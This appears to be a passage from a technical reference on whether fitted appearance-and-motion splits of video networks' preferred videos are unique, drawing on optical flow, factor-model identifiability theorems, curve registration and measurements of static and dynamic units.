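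| Template | Offsets in the first frame | Offsets in the second frame | Change in offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 at every pixel |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 0, −2 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | −1 at every pixel |

The last column matters because Li and Li display motion as the difference between adjacent displacement fields, with hue for direction and brightness for size. In such a display, turning the template round reverses every direction, rotating it by 90 degrees rotates every direction by 90 degrees, and enlarging it makes every movement larger. The video itself stays exactly the same in all three cases.

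Requiring the template to resemble the first frame, as Li and Li do, rules out most of these rearrangements, but the result then depends on which frame is chosen. Suppose a pattern doubles in size between the first frame and the eighth. Using the eighth frame as the template instead of the first doubles every displayed movement, at least for the part of the pattern that stays in view.

The movement can be described independently of the template by matching each pixel in one frame to the pixel in the next frame that reads from the same template position. This matching is the map ψ_{t+1}⁻¹ ∘ ψ_t, in which φ cancels out. For both rows of the table, it shows the pattern moving one pixel to the left. It works only where the displacement fields do not fold, since a folded field gives the same template position to several pixels. Still, displaying these matches instead of differences between displacement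 fields would remove the ambiguity in many cases.

### Movements that leave no trace

Other ambiguities remain even if the template is fixed. A template of vertical stripes does not change in brightness from top to bottom, so adding any vertical offset to any pixel leaves the video unchanged. More generally, a pixel can read from anywhere along a line of equal colour. In a template of concentric rings, these lines are circles, so a video of motionless rings could equally show rings that spin, each at its own speed and in its own direction.

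A real object can move without producing any optical flow. Horn and Schunck describe a plain, shaded ball that rotates without changing the image, because the shading depends on the light and stays where it is. This is the opposite of the rings, which can have large displacements although nothing in the video changes.

Flat regions allow even more freedom. In a uniform patch of 10 × 10 pixels, each pixel can read from any of 100 positions, so whole-pixel offsets that stay within the patch already give 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, displacement fields for a single frame. A smoothness penalty eliminates nearly all of them, but more than one may remain. If vertical stripes fill the frame, for example, a uniform vertical offset of 0, 3 or −7 pixels incurs no penalty because neighbouring offsets are equal. The other terms in Li and Li's fit don't distinguish these offsets either, apart from effects at the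 edges of the frame, so the result depends on the fit's starting values and the path it takes.

Exact ties between neighbouring positions are rarer in a detailed colour texture, because all three channels have to match. But Li and Li's fit allows small errors, so near-matches can have a similar effect.

The streaks that Bladon and Bent found in their motionless pictures for the motion region MT are particularly hard to split into appearance and motion. A streak looks like the trace of something that moved along its length, but its colour is nearly the same all the way along. Movement in that direction therefore hardly changes the video, and a displacement field can't reliably capture it. The streak also doesn't show which way the object went. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Animation from Blur* that a motion-blurred region is compatible with both forward and backward movement.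 An image with ten such regions that move independently has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of directions.

### A template that works for every video

If nothing restricts the displacement fields, they can account for the whole video. The calculations in this subsection are original to this reference.

Start with grey videos. Let the template be a plain ramp of 128 columns, numbered from 0 to 127, which goes from black (brightness 0) on the left to white (brightness 1) on the right. A pixel in column x that should have brightness b can get it from position 127b, so its horizontal offset is

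127b − x

With blending between columns, the template and displacement fields reproduce any grey video exactly. All the information about the video is in the displacement fields, not the template. These fields are just the video's brightness values in another form.

This split makes changes in brightness look like movement. A pixel in column 40 with brightness 0.5 reads from position 63.5, so its offset is 23.5. If its brightness rises to 0.6 in the next frame, it reads from position 76.2 and its offset becomes 36.2. In a display like Li and Li's, the pixel appears to move 12.7 pixels to the right, although it has only become brighter. Every pixel that brightens appears to move right, and every pixel that darkens appears to move left.

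Colour videos need a chart instead of a ramp. A template of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 positions. The most levels it can fit for each of the three colour channels is 25, which gives 25³ = 15,625 colours with one pixel each. The levels are 1/24 of the range apart, so if each pixel of a video reads from the closest colour on the chart, the error in each channel is at most 1/48 of the range (about 2%), or 5.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Most people would find the copy hard to tell from the original.

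Li and Li's fit would not produce this chart, since it looks nothing like the first frame and needs extremely irregular offsets. But the first frame can also serve as a palette. An unrelated later frame can take all its colours from the first frame if they occur anywhere in it. In a busy texture, a suitable colour may be only a few pixels away. Only the penalty on irregular offsets discourages this, not the similarity term, and the reconstruction error can outweigh that penalty.

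The warp model alone puts almost no constraint on a video. Describing a video as one texture in motion is informative only if the analyst also specifies how regular the movements must be, and the information then comes mostly from that requirement. Horn and Schunck similarly wrote about optical flow that if every point can move independently, "there is little hope of recovering the velocities".

### How video editors choose among templates

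Video editing software often uses the same model. An editor changes the template once, for example by repainting a car, and the displacement fields carry the change to every frame. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CoDeF*, found that more flexible displacement fields made editing harder, because they could reproduce the video faithfully even from a distorted, unnatural template, which is of little use to an editor.

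Their solution is to fit smooth, coarse movements first and gradually allow finer ones. They also run a separate program that estimates optical flow. Where its forward and backward estimates agree, they encourage matching points in successive frames to map to the same place in the template. This adds information from outside the fit, but the flow program also makes assumptions.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deformable Sprites for Unsupervised Video Decomposition*, split a video into several moving layers, each with its own texture. They call the problem "severely ill-posed" because many sets of layers could reproduce a video perfectly and still group its parts nonsensically. They describe each layer's movement with smooth curves that have few adjustable values, instead of giving each pixel a free offset. The background can change only as a flat picture does when the camera moves, which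 takes eight numbers at each moment. *NaRCan* (2024) combines this kind of transformation with free offsets. It argues that a common smoothness penalty prevents extreme offsets but gives no meaningful guidance about what the offsets should be.

These choices are easy to defend in video editing, where a natural-looking template is useful even if other templates are possible. The split only needs to make the repainted car look right in every frame. But interpreting a template as the texture that a kernel prefers is a claim about the network, and the template's natural appearance is not evidence for that claim.

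### One drifting pattern or two flickering ones

So far, the equivalent splits have all followed the warp model. A video can also have exact descriptions under two different models. A *grating* is a pattern of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, like a wave. A grating that drifts to the right has the brightness cos(kx − ωt), where k sets how closely the stripes are spaced and ω how fast the brightness changes at each pixel. A standard identity from trigonometry gives

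cos(kx − ωt) = cos kx cos ωt + sin kx sin ωt

The left-hand side is the warp model, with the template cos kx and a uniform offset of −ωt/k. The right-hand side is a separable model with two still gratings, a quarter of a wavelength apart, that fade in and out in turn.

Suppose the grating has a wavelength of 8 pixels and drifts one pixel per frame. Frame 0 contains only the cosine grating. In frame 1, both gratings have a weight of about 0.71, and in frame 2 only the sine grating remains. By frame 4, the cosine grating is back with its contrast reversed. Each description reproduces every frame perfectly, so we can't choose between them by comparing their errors.

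The result depends on how many still patterns the analyst allows. Höfling and colleagues kept one per colour channel, but two would have represented the drift exactly. More complicated textures usually need more. One that consists of many waves may require up to two still patterns for each wave, while the warp model still needs only one template and a uniform offset. For such a video, the warp model is the more economical description. The identity also works in the other direction:

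cos kx cos ωt = ½ cos(kx − ωt) + ½ cos(kx + ωt)

A grating that flickers in place is the sum of two gratings that drift in opposite directions, and neither drift nor flicker is mathematically more basic.

Freeman, Adelson and Heeger (1991), in *Motion Without Movement*, used the identity to create a visual illusion. They filtered a photograph of Albert Einstein with two filters whose ripples were a quarter of a cycle apart, and mixed the two still images with the weights cos ωt and sin ωt. Viewers see Einstein move continuously to the right, although his position doesn't change. They suggested using the effect in air traffic control, where each aircraft symbol could show its direction of travel while staying at the correct position on the screen.

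The sequence consists of two still pictures, each with its own time course, but people see movement. This is a fact about human vision, and inspecting the pixel values could not have revealed it. Similarly, one would have to study the responses of a unit in a video network to find out whether "movement" or "flicker" better describes what excites it.

Gratings are also ambiguous in another way, even within the warp model. Shifting a grating by a whole wavelength leaves it unchanged, so if the wavelength is 8 pixels, a shift of 5 pixels to the right gives the same frame as a shift of 3 to the left or 13 to the right. Even the rule "choose the smallest movement" fails for a shift of 4 pixels, because shifts of 4 to the left and 4 to the right are the same size and give the same frame. Li and Li's smoothness penalty doesn't help, since it is zero for any uniform offset.

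The penalty also applies to each frame separately. Suppose an 8-pixel grating moves steadily, with offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four successive frames. Offsets of 0, 1, −6 and 3 produce the same video. The steady offsets change by +1, +1 and +1 between frames, but the others change by +1, −7 and +9, which looks like violent jitter. In a repetitive texture, the offsets of neighbouring patches could also be shifted by different multiples of the wavelength, so that the patches appear to move in opposite directions. The penalty discourages this because it increases at the borders between such patches, but a fit that starts from random numbers may get stuck in such an arrangement.

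This could explain some of the interleaved patches that Li and Li report, but not the jitter in the videos themselves. One could estimate how much it contributes by looking for offsets that differ by about one repeat of the texture.

### How flow researchers found the true motion

Researchers who work on optical flow also have to choose among many possible answers, but they can check their choices against the true motion in computer-generated scenes, where the movement of every object is known. Baker and colleagues rendered trees, rocks and city streets, and projected the three-dimensional movement of every surface onto the image to get the exact flow. In *A naturalistic open source movie for optical flow evaluation* (2012), Butler, Wulff and colleagues used an animated film because true flow is difficult to measure in real scenes with natural motion. They compared the film's statistics with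 those of similar-looking clips from real movies to check that it was realistic enough. *Spring* (2023), a benchmark taken from another animated film, has 23,812 frames of true motion, about 15 times as many as the 2012 benchmark.

For real objects, Baker and colleagues covered a small scene with fine droplets of fluorescent paint, hidden by using colours close to those of the objects. A computer photographed the scene in ordinary light and again in ultraviolet light, moved it very slightly, and repeated the process. The droplets glow in ultraviolet light, which gives even a plain surface a detailed texture that software can track. Baker and colleagues tracked small windows of this texture forwards and backwards through the sequence and discarded any point where the two results disagreed.

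The flow programs received only every 40th ordinary photograph, reduced to a sixth of its width and height. At that size the droplets almost disappear, so the programs had to estimate motion without them. The measured motion was accurate to about 1/60 of a pixel in the reduced images. The method chooses between the possible movements by adding data, like the person in the earlier example who reports a second product, rather than by using a better prior.

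Baker and colleagues had the true motion, so they could test whether a program that predicts images well also estimates motion well. They ranked 24 methods by the accuracy of their flow and by how well that flow predicted an unseen frame between two given ones. On four scenes with both measures, the correlation between the average ranks was 0.763. In a scene with a teddy bear, the method that predicted the frame best came ninth for flow, with an average error of 0.76 pixels. The method with the most accurate flow had an average error of 0.50 pixels but came sixth at predicting the frame. The best predictor's flow errors were mainly in plain areas of the background, where a wrong offset still gives nearly the right colour.

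Baker and colleagues conclude that predicting frames well is only limited evidence that a method has found the true motion. A good reconstruction by Li and Li's method is even weaker evidence that the movements are right, because the method is fitted to every frame it reconstructs, whereas the flow programs predicted a frame that was not part of their input.

It is also unclear what would make one split of a preferred video the right one, since no object moved in front of a camera. One could render a known texture with known movements and check whether the fit recovers them. This would test the fitting procedure, but it would not show that a preferred video was made of the same kinds of part. Restricting the parts can sometimes leave only one solution, as theorems on factor models show, but the analyst still has to justify the restriction by how the network responds, since there was no real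 movement to measure.

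## When does a factor model have only one solution?

A *factor model* explains many observed numbers by a few hidden ones, the factors. Psychologists developed the first such models to explain people's scores on many tests by a few abilities, and statisticians have since proved theorems about which assumptions make the factors unique. A split of a preferred video into patterns, time courses or displacement fields is also a factor model, so these theorems show what an analyst would have to assume or measure to make the split unique.

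### Two factors and a rotation

In linear factor analysis, the observed numbers x are weighted sums of the factors f. A table L contains the weights, called *loadings*:

x = Lf = (LR)(Rᵀf)

The second form holds for any rotation R, because Rᵀ rotates the factors and R rotates them back. The rotated loadings and factors therefore fit the data exactly as well as the original ones.

Suppose students' scores on three tests, measured from the class average, depend on two factors, and one student has the values 2 and 1. A rotation of about 53 degrees changes these values to 2 and −1, and changes the loadings as follows:

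| Test | Original loadings | Score with factors 2 and 1 | Rotated loadings | Score with factors 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5, 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 3, −4 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Mathematics | 0, 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 4, 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Mixed | 5, 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 7, −1 | 14 + 1 = 15 |

The original factors look like language ability and mathematical ability. The first rotated factor raises all three scores, like a general ability, and the second looks like a leaning towards mathematics and away from language. Both pairs of factors give the right scores for every student.

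Testing more students doesn't help if the factors are independent and follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) of equal width. The probability of a pair of values then depends only on the sum of their squares, which is 5 for both (2, 1) and (2, −1). A rotation never changes this sum, so the rotated factors have the same distribution as the original ones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, but n tests have only about n²/2 covariances, too few to determine the n² loadings of n factors.

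### Factors that are not Gaussian

*Independent component analysis* rules out the rotation above by assuming that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. Suppose each factor is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise 5 or −5. The rotation turns (5, 0) into (3, −4). Whenever the first rotated factor is 3, the second must be −4, so the rotated factors are not independent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short general proof for factors with smooth distributions. With two factors, let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of their probability densities. Suppose that rotating the factors by some angle, with cosine c and sine s, gives a new pair that is also independent. The logarithm of the new pair's joint density is then a function of the first new factor plus a function of the second, so its mixed second derivative is zero:

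cs · [g₁″(f₁) − g₂″(f₂)] = 0

If c or s is zero, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or reverses their signs. Otherwise, g₁″(f₁) must equal g₂″(f₂) for all values of f₁ and f₂, which is possible only if both are the same constant. The logarithms of the densities are then quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian. Unless both factors are Gaussian, they are therefore unique apart from their order, sign and scale.

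Psychologists were rotating factors long before this theory became well known. *Varimax*, a method from 1958, chooses the rotation that makes a few factor values large and most of them small. In its simplest form, varimax maximises the sum of the factors' average fourth powers. In the newspaper example, this sum is 125 for the original factors and about 85 after the rotation. For Gaussian factors, the sum is the same at every angle, so nothing in the data would favour varimax's choice.

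Rohe and Zeng (2020) proved in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that varimax recovers the real factors if they are independent and *leptokurtic*. A factor is leptokurtic if the average fourth power of its deviations from its mean, divided by its squared variance, exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. In the newspaper example the ratio is 10. Rohe and Zeng also proved that any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. Statistics textbooks, however, have usually treated varimax as an aid to interpretation that cannot recover real factors.

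An analyst can partly check the condition by plotting the factors against each other in pairs. Sparse, independent factors produce streaks of points that radiate from the centre, while a round cloud gives no reason to prefer one rotation. Rohe and Zeng analysed the words in 300,000 New York Times articles. They removed 12 of 50 components because a few articles dominated them, then kept the leading eight. The plots showed clear streaks, which varimax aligned with the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the factors are not Gaussian, but independence remains largely an assumption. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) shows that success also depends on the number of samples, the number of factors and how far the factors are from Gaussian.

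The separable model has the same problem with rotation. Each frame is an observation, the still patterns are the loadings, and the values of the time courses are the factors. Höfling and colleagues kept one pattern per colour channel, which leaves nothing to rotate. With two patterns, a drifting grating has a different split for every angle θ:

cos(kx − ωt) = cos(kx − θ) cos(ωt − θ) + sin(kx − θ) sin(ωt − θ)

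Independent component analysis can't distinguish between these splits. Plotted against each other, the two time courses trace a circle at a steady speed, and a circle looks the same after any rotation. Although the time courses aren't Gaussian, they depend on each other, which violates the method's assumption of independence.

### Nonlinear models

The linear theorems don't cover the warp model, because a video is not a weighted sum of a texture and its movements. For nonlinear models, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the data can be any smooth, invertible function of the factors, many different sets of independent factors can produce the same data. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the idea to a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

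The construction works for any two related quantities, such as height and weight. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and together the two numbers still determine the weight. But we could instead keep the weight and replace the height with its percentile among people of the same weight. In each pair, the two numbers are independent and contain all the original information, but the two pairs are different sets of factors. Assuming that the factors are not Gaussian doesn't make the solution unique, because a further transformation can give each factor any distribution.

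In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number corresponds to one real factor. For any set of independent factors, there is another set with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

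The rotation from linear factor analysis can produce such a set. Suppose two factors are independent and equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. We can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair as in the exam example, and convert the results back to percentiles. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The pair (0.50, 0.50) stays the same, but (0.84, 0.50) becomes about (0.72, 0.21), so changing one old factor changes both new ones. A generator that first undoes the transformation produces exactly the same data from the new factors, so no method that uses only the data can identify the real set.

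*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, points out that even infinite data would not help. It also notes that the theorem concerns arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that favours the right factors. In that case, success depends on whether the method's built-in preferences match that structure, which the data alone can't confirm.

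The warp model has no unique solution, because it allows equivalent splits, such as those from a change of template. Neither theorem proves this, because the warp model doesn't allow arbitrary functions. The theorems matter more for an analyst who hopes to avoid the warp model's assumptions by training a flexible network to learn appearance and motion on its own.

### Extra information that makes the factors unique

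Data recorded over time can help make the solution unique. If two sources are independent, the value of one at any moment is independent of the other's value at every moment. The Darmois construction guarantees independence only at the same moment, so this stronger requirement excludes many false solutions. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the sources are unique, apart from their order and a rescaling of each, if they depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian.

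An *auxiliary variable* can have a similar effect. This is an extra observed quantity that changes how the factors are distributed, such as a label for each segment of a recording whose sources vary more in some segments than in others. In the simplest models of this kind, one can recover only the square of each source. If a source represented horizontal movement, its square would give the speed but not the direction.

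A preferred video has an order in time, but Li and Li's videos have only 16 frames. The search also affects how the frames follow one another. For the billiards unit, Feichtenhofer and colleagues got steady or explosive motion depending on the penalty they used, so a method that relies on structure in time could recover properties of the penalty.

Another way to get a single solution is to observe pairs in which one factor stays the same. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a static factor and a varying one, then replaces the static factor with the sum of that factor and the square of the varying one. A generator that subtracts the square again produces the same observations, so the observations alone can't show that the new factor isn't static. A pair of observations known to share the original static factor can show this, because the new factor changes between them.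 For example, if the original static factor is 2 in both observations and the varying one changes from 1 to 2, the new factor changes from 3 to 6.

Their method recovers the two groups of factors in two steps:

1. A network learns to predict its own representation of one state from that of a related state. If the states are Gaussian and their statistics don't drift, the best solution excludes all nonlinear mixing and leaves only an unknown rotation.
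2. Pairs with the same static factors but different varying factors fix how the rotation divides the two groups.

The exam example shows why the second step works even with Gaussian factors. Suppose the student takes a language course that has no effect on mathematics, and the original factors change from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The rotated factors change from (2, −1) to (2.6, −1.8), so only the original description has a factor that stayed the same.

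The varying part has to change in every direction across the pairs. If a robot's camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed combination, some other combination never changes, and the method can't distinguish it from a static factor. The theorem tolerates small errors. If the supposedly static part differs within pairs by a mean square of at most ε, and the varying part changes by a mean square of at least μ in every direction, the remaining mixing is at most √(ε/μ). For ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.25, that is 0.2. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) contains a related theorem for data from several domains that share content but differ in style.

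Suitable pairs of preferred videos are hard to obtain. An analyst could apply two different displacement fields to a fitted template, but calling the results "the same appearance with different motion" already assumes that the split is right.

### Static and dynamic factors in video

Several recent theorems concern factors that stay constant through a video and factors that change. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2024) assumes that every frame is an invertible function of static and dynamic factors. It proves that, given unlimited videos, a code contains the static factors and nothing else if it is the same for every frame of a video and keeps all the information about those factors. A second code then contains the remaining dynamic information if it is independent of the first and the two together determine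 the video.

The training procedure estimates a static code from each frame, shuffles these estimates among the frames of the same video, and reconstructs each frame with another frame's estimate. Information specific to one frame then doesn't help reconstruction if it is stored in the static code.

*Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that content is identifiable under several conditions. The model must reproduce the distribution of videos exactly, and its dynamic factors must be independent of its content. The frames must also vary enough with the factors, and the proof needs at least three observations over time. With stronger conditions on how the dynamics change, separate movements such as blinking and turning the head are identifiable too.

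Shen and colleagues note that most models that separate motion from identity make the two independent, but Simon and colleagues argue that in real videos they often aren't. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn but a heart doesn't, so an object's shape affects which rotations a video can show. When Simon and colleagues replaced the dynamic code in a test on moving shapes, a classifier still recognised the object's shape in 99% of cases with their method, compared with at most 74% with three earlier methods. An analyst studying a video network could want to find dependence, such as a unit's preference for one texture moving left and another moving right. A split that requires independence would hide that preference.

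Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as static depends on the dataset. In one set of cartoon clips, characters never turn round within a clip, so the method treats the direction they face as part of their identity. With a single preferred video, there are no other clips to compare, so everything that happens to stay constant would count as appearance.

*Physics from Video* (2026) is an exception because its method needs very little footage. It shows that one trajectory can be enough to identify the law of motion in a video if a single hidden quantity follows a linear second-order equation, as the position of a weight on a spring does. The appearance of the frames must also depend consistently on that quantity. The method tolerates some background noise and camera shake, but the paper doesn't claim that its theory covers arbitrary real videos. There is even less reason to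 expect such an equation in a preferred video, which isn't a recording of a physical object.

### Separating height from timing in curves

The closest analogue of the warp model comes from the statistics of curves. Children's growth curves, for example, differ in height, which statisticians call *amplitude variation*, and in timing, which they call *phase variation*. They call aligning the curves *registration*. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple ambiguous case, a set of parallel sloping lines. If one line is 2 units above another and both rise by 1 unit per day, the gap could be a 2-unit difference in height or a two-day difference in timing.

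Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017), in *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, determined when the separation is unique. In their model, each observed curve has the form

X̃(t) = ξ φ(T⁻¹(t))

Here φ is the shape all the curves share, ξ is a random height for each curve, and T is a random *warp*, which stretches and compresses time. The warp model for video has the same structure. Each frame corresponds to one curve, φ is the template, and T⁻¹(t) is the template position that gives a pixel its value. ξ would be the frame's contrast.

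The separation is unique, apart from a shared change of sign in φ and ξ, under the following conditions:

- The amplitude variation has *rank one*: once the timing is right, all the curves are multiples of the same curve.
- The average warp is the identity, so that time runs neither fast nor slow overall.
- Each warp is smooth, strictly increasing and maps the whole time interval onto itself.
- The common curve is smooth and never flat over an interval.

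The second condition fixes the common time scale. Without it, one could stretch the shared curve and adjust every warp to compensate, just as with a change of template.

The proof uses the total distance that a curve travels up and down. Suppose one curve rises from 0 to 6 and falls to 2, while another rises from 0 to 12 and falls to 4. The total distances are 10 and 20, but both curves have covered 60% of their distance at the peak. Warping can change when a curve reaches its peak, but the peak stays at the 60% point. So if the first curve peaks at time 0.4 and the second at time 0.6, the difference must come from timing. If these are the only two curves, the common curve peaks at the average time, 0.5. Repeating this for every percentage gives the warps exactly, without a smoothness penalty. Undoing the warps then gives the common shape and the heights.

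If the aligned curves can combine two different shapes, this argument no longer works, because a curve may reach 60% of its distance early owing to its shape and not its timing. Chakraborty and Panaretos show with a series of counterexamples that uniqueness can fail completely at rank two. In one of them, the observed curves are straight lines:

X(t) = ξ(2t − 1), for t from 0 to 1

They could be exactly what they seem, lines of different steepness with no variation in timing. Alternatively, give each curve a random number w between −½ and ½, with an average of zero, and define

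T(t) = t − w sin(πt)/π

Y(t) = X(T(t)) = ξ(2t − 1) − 2ξw sin(πt)/π

Every T is strictly increasing, and the average T is the identity. The curves Y have rank two, since they combine a straight line with a sine curve. But warping Y by T gives Y(T⁻¹(t)) = X(t), the same straight lines as before.

For example, let ξ = 10 and w = 0.4. The curve Y sags to about −2.5 at time 0.5, where the straight line would be at 0. The warp moves this point to time 0.37, where the straight line is also at about −2.5. Under this second explanation, every curve bends, and the distortion in its timing exactly straightens it. Replacing sin(πt)/π by sin(3πt)/(3π), sin(5πt)/(5π) and so on gives infinitely many further explanations.

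Smoothness penalties don't solve the problem. One common penalty is on the squared difference between a warp and the identity, and another is on the warp's squared second derivative. Limiting w to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 divides both by 2,500, and even smaller values of w bring them as close to zero as one likes. Both are exactly zero for the explanation without warping, so a strict minimiser would choose it, giving a unique but wrong answer if the curves had really been warped. Other counterexamples show that uniqueness can still fail when the curves are restricted to cubic splines (smoothly joined cubic pieces) or when every curve is known to peak at the same time.

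Small departures from rank one cause smaller errors. In Chakraborty and Panaretos's simulations, the median error in the recovered curves was at most 12.9% in any setting for curves of rank two, but reached 29.8% for rank three. These errors are measured from the curves the simulations started with, which are only one of several possible explanations of the data.

They also applied the method to the growth of 159 beetle larvae. The leading pattern of variation explained 78.4% of the total before registration and 99.72% afterwards. This result, which they take as support for the rank-one model, is weak evidence for it. If curves only rise and all start from the same value, the method turns them into exact multiples of one curve, whatever the true explanation. The larvae's curves mostly rise from small initial masses, so a value near 100% was almost inevitable. A similar check on a video could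 be equally misleading wherever brightness only increases across the frame.

### From curves to images

For a video one pixel high, the theorem nearly shows that the warp model is identifiable. Panaretos and Zemel (2016) point out in *Amplitude and Phase Variation of Point Processes* that a single curve's height and timing can't be separated without further assumptions, but this video gives one curve per frame. Requiring the warps to average to the identity over those frames would rule out changes of template. The pattern would also have to stay within the frame and keep its order from left to right.

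The proof does not extend to ordinary images. A curve goes through its values one after another, so the percentage of the distance covered identifies each point. An image has no such order, and points of equal brightness usually form lines. Movement along these lines does not change the image, which is the aperture problem again.

The warps from the counterexample are enough to show that uniqueness fails. Suppose the template is a set of vertical stripes, and each frame stretches it vertically by T, with t as the height in the frame and a new random w each time. The warps are smooth and increasing, their average is the identity, and the contrast never changes, so the amplitude variation has rank one. But every frame is identical to the template, so a motionless picture explains the frames equally well. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a curve that is never flat over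 an interval, and the brightness of these stripes is constant from top to bottom.

It might still be possible to prove that the solution is unique if the textures are detailed, their three colour channels vary in sufficiently different directions, and the displacement fields can't fold or jump. Li and Li's fit discourages folds and jumps but doesn't rule them out.

### What a single preferred video can satisfy

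Most of these theorems require variation across many samples, but a preferred video is a single optimised sample. Repeating the search produces more videos, but their distribution depends on the starting noise, the number of steps and the regulariser. Even if these videos met a theorem's conditions, the factors would describe the videos the search tends to find, and the network might not use those factors.

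| Result | Main conditions for uniqueness | Can one preferred video meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear independent components (Hyvärinen and colleagues) | Weighted sums; independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian | Rarely: there are few frames, and the time courses of a moving pattern are usually dependent |
| Varimax (Rohe and Zeng) | Weighted sums; independent, leptokurtic factors | Rarely, for the same reasons |
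| Nonlinear components with time structure (Hyvärinen and colleagues) | Long recordings; independent sources that depend on their own past | No: the video is too short, and the search shapes its time structure |
| Paired views (Hua and colleagues) | Gaussian states; pairs that share the static factors and vary in every other direction | No: making the pairs requires a split |
| Static and dynamic factors (Simon and colleagues) | Unlimited videos; frames that are invertible functions of the factors | No |
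| Content and motion (Shen and colleagues) | The full distribution of videos; content independent of motion | No |
| Law of motion (*Physics from Video*) | One hidden quantity that obeys a linear second-order equation | Only if the video happens to follow such an equation |
| Height and timing of curves (Chakraborty and Panaretos) | Rank one; increasing warps that average to the identity | Possibly for a single row of pixels, but not for whole images |

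## Do video networks themselves separate appearance from motion?

The warp model can describe almost any video, so fitting it to a preferred video doesn't show that the network separates appearance from motion. The split is more plausible if the network does separate them. For example, if a unit responds more strongly to leftward than to rightward motion whatever texture is moving, we can describe that preference without mentioning texture. But if the unit prefers leftward motion for stripes and rightward motion for spots, a displacement field alone can't describe its preference. Some networks are designed to separate appearance from motion, and others might learn to do so during training.

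### What each architecture divides

Two-stream networks separate appearance from motion most clearly. Before the streams merge, activations in the image stream depend only on the image, and activations in the flow stream depend only on optical flow. But flow also contains some information about appearance. The flow of a waving hand has the outline of a hand, so a unit in the flow stream could respond to shape.

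Networks with *factorised convolutions* replace each 3D kernel with a 2D kernel that filters each frame, followed by a 1D kernel that filters the results over time. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* proposed a network of this kind. The two steps correspond to the separable model, in which a still pattern changes in strength over time, rather than to a split into appearance and motion, in which a texture moves.

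A unit with one spatial filter followed by one temporal filter responds equally strongly to a grating drifting left or right. The spatial filter reduces each frame to one number, which rises and falls at the same rate in both cases, so the temporal filter receives the same wave apart from a shift in time. To distinguish the directions, the network has to combine at least two spatial filters. If these are a quarter of a wavelength apart, their outputs are cos ωt and sin ωt for rightward drift, and cos ωt and −sin ωt for leftward drift. Delaying the first output by a quarter of a cycle turns it into sin ωt. Adding the second output then gives 2 sin ωt for rightward drift and zero for leftward drift, so the combination responds to only one direction even though none of its filters measures displacement.

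Full 3D convolutions, as in C3D and I3D, weight pixels and frames together, so their design does not separate appearance from motion. The design of *video transformers* doesn't either. They cut a video into small blocks, represent each block by a list of numbers, and repeatedly update each list using the others, a process called *attention*. Units in either kind of network might still specialise in appearance or motion during training, but one can only find out by measuring them.

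### Counting static and dynamic units

Kowal, Siam and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022, in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They call information *static* if a single frame provides it and *dynamic* if it takes several frames. They preferred "dynamic" to "motion" because a stationary flashing light changes without moving. Their method counts both kinds of change as dynamic, so it can't distinguish movement from flicker.

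To measure each kind of information, they made pairs of videos that share only one of them:

- In a *dynamic pair*, both videos show the same clip, but a program has repainted them in different artistic styles. The colours and textures differ, while the movements stay the same.
- In a *static pair*, both videos have the same style and the same frames, but in a shuffled order.

They averaged each channel's activation over the whole video and calculated how strongly the averages for the two videos in a pair correlate across many pairs. A channel counts as *dynamic* if the correlation exceeds 0.5 only for dynamic pairs, *static* if it does so only for static pairs, *joint* if it does so for both, and *residual* if it does so for neither.

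A unit counts as joint if it tolerates both repainting and shuffling, but it need not encode both appearance and motion. For example, a unit that detects the shape of a hand, moving or not, responds similarly after either change, so it counts as joint although it ignores motion. A unit that responds only to red stripes moving left changes its response in both cases, so it counts as residual, although it needs a specific combination of appearance and motion.

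Most single-stream networks had mainly static and joint units in their last layer. The main exceptions came from *SlowFast*, whose two branches both receive ordinary frames, one at a low frame rate and the other at a high one. The fast branch had many dynamic units, and so did a version of it that Kowal and colleagues trained alone. In the two transformers, the dynamic score rose until about halfway through the network and then levelled off or fell slightly.

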